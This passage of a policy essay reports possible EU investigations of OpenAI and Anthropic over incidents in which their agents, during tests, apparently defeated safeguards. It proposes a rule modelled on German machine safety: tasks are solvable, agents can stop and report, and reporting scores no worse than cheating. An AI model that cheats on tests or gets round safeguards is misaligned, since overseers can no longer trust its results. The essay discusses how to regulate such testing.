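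On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The possible fine is up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, large enough to affect how it weighs a month's delay.

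The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents were taking part in tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but Stanciuc notes that legal experts had questioned this reading in October. If the experts are right, both the law and the market would protect users of the finished product without addressing the research set-ups.

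German machine safety suggests how to write a rule for tests of AI agents. Inspectors in Germany can treat a machine as unsafe if operators have a strong incentive to defeat its safeguards, without waiting for an injury or proving what an operator was thinking. A regulator could likewise require a developer to show, before a large test, that the tasks are solvable as far as anyone knows, that an agent can stop and report, and that doing so scores no worse than cheating. Inspectors could check this without first discovering a breach, but they would still need access to research that companies prefer to keep private.
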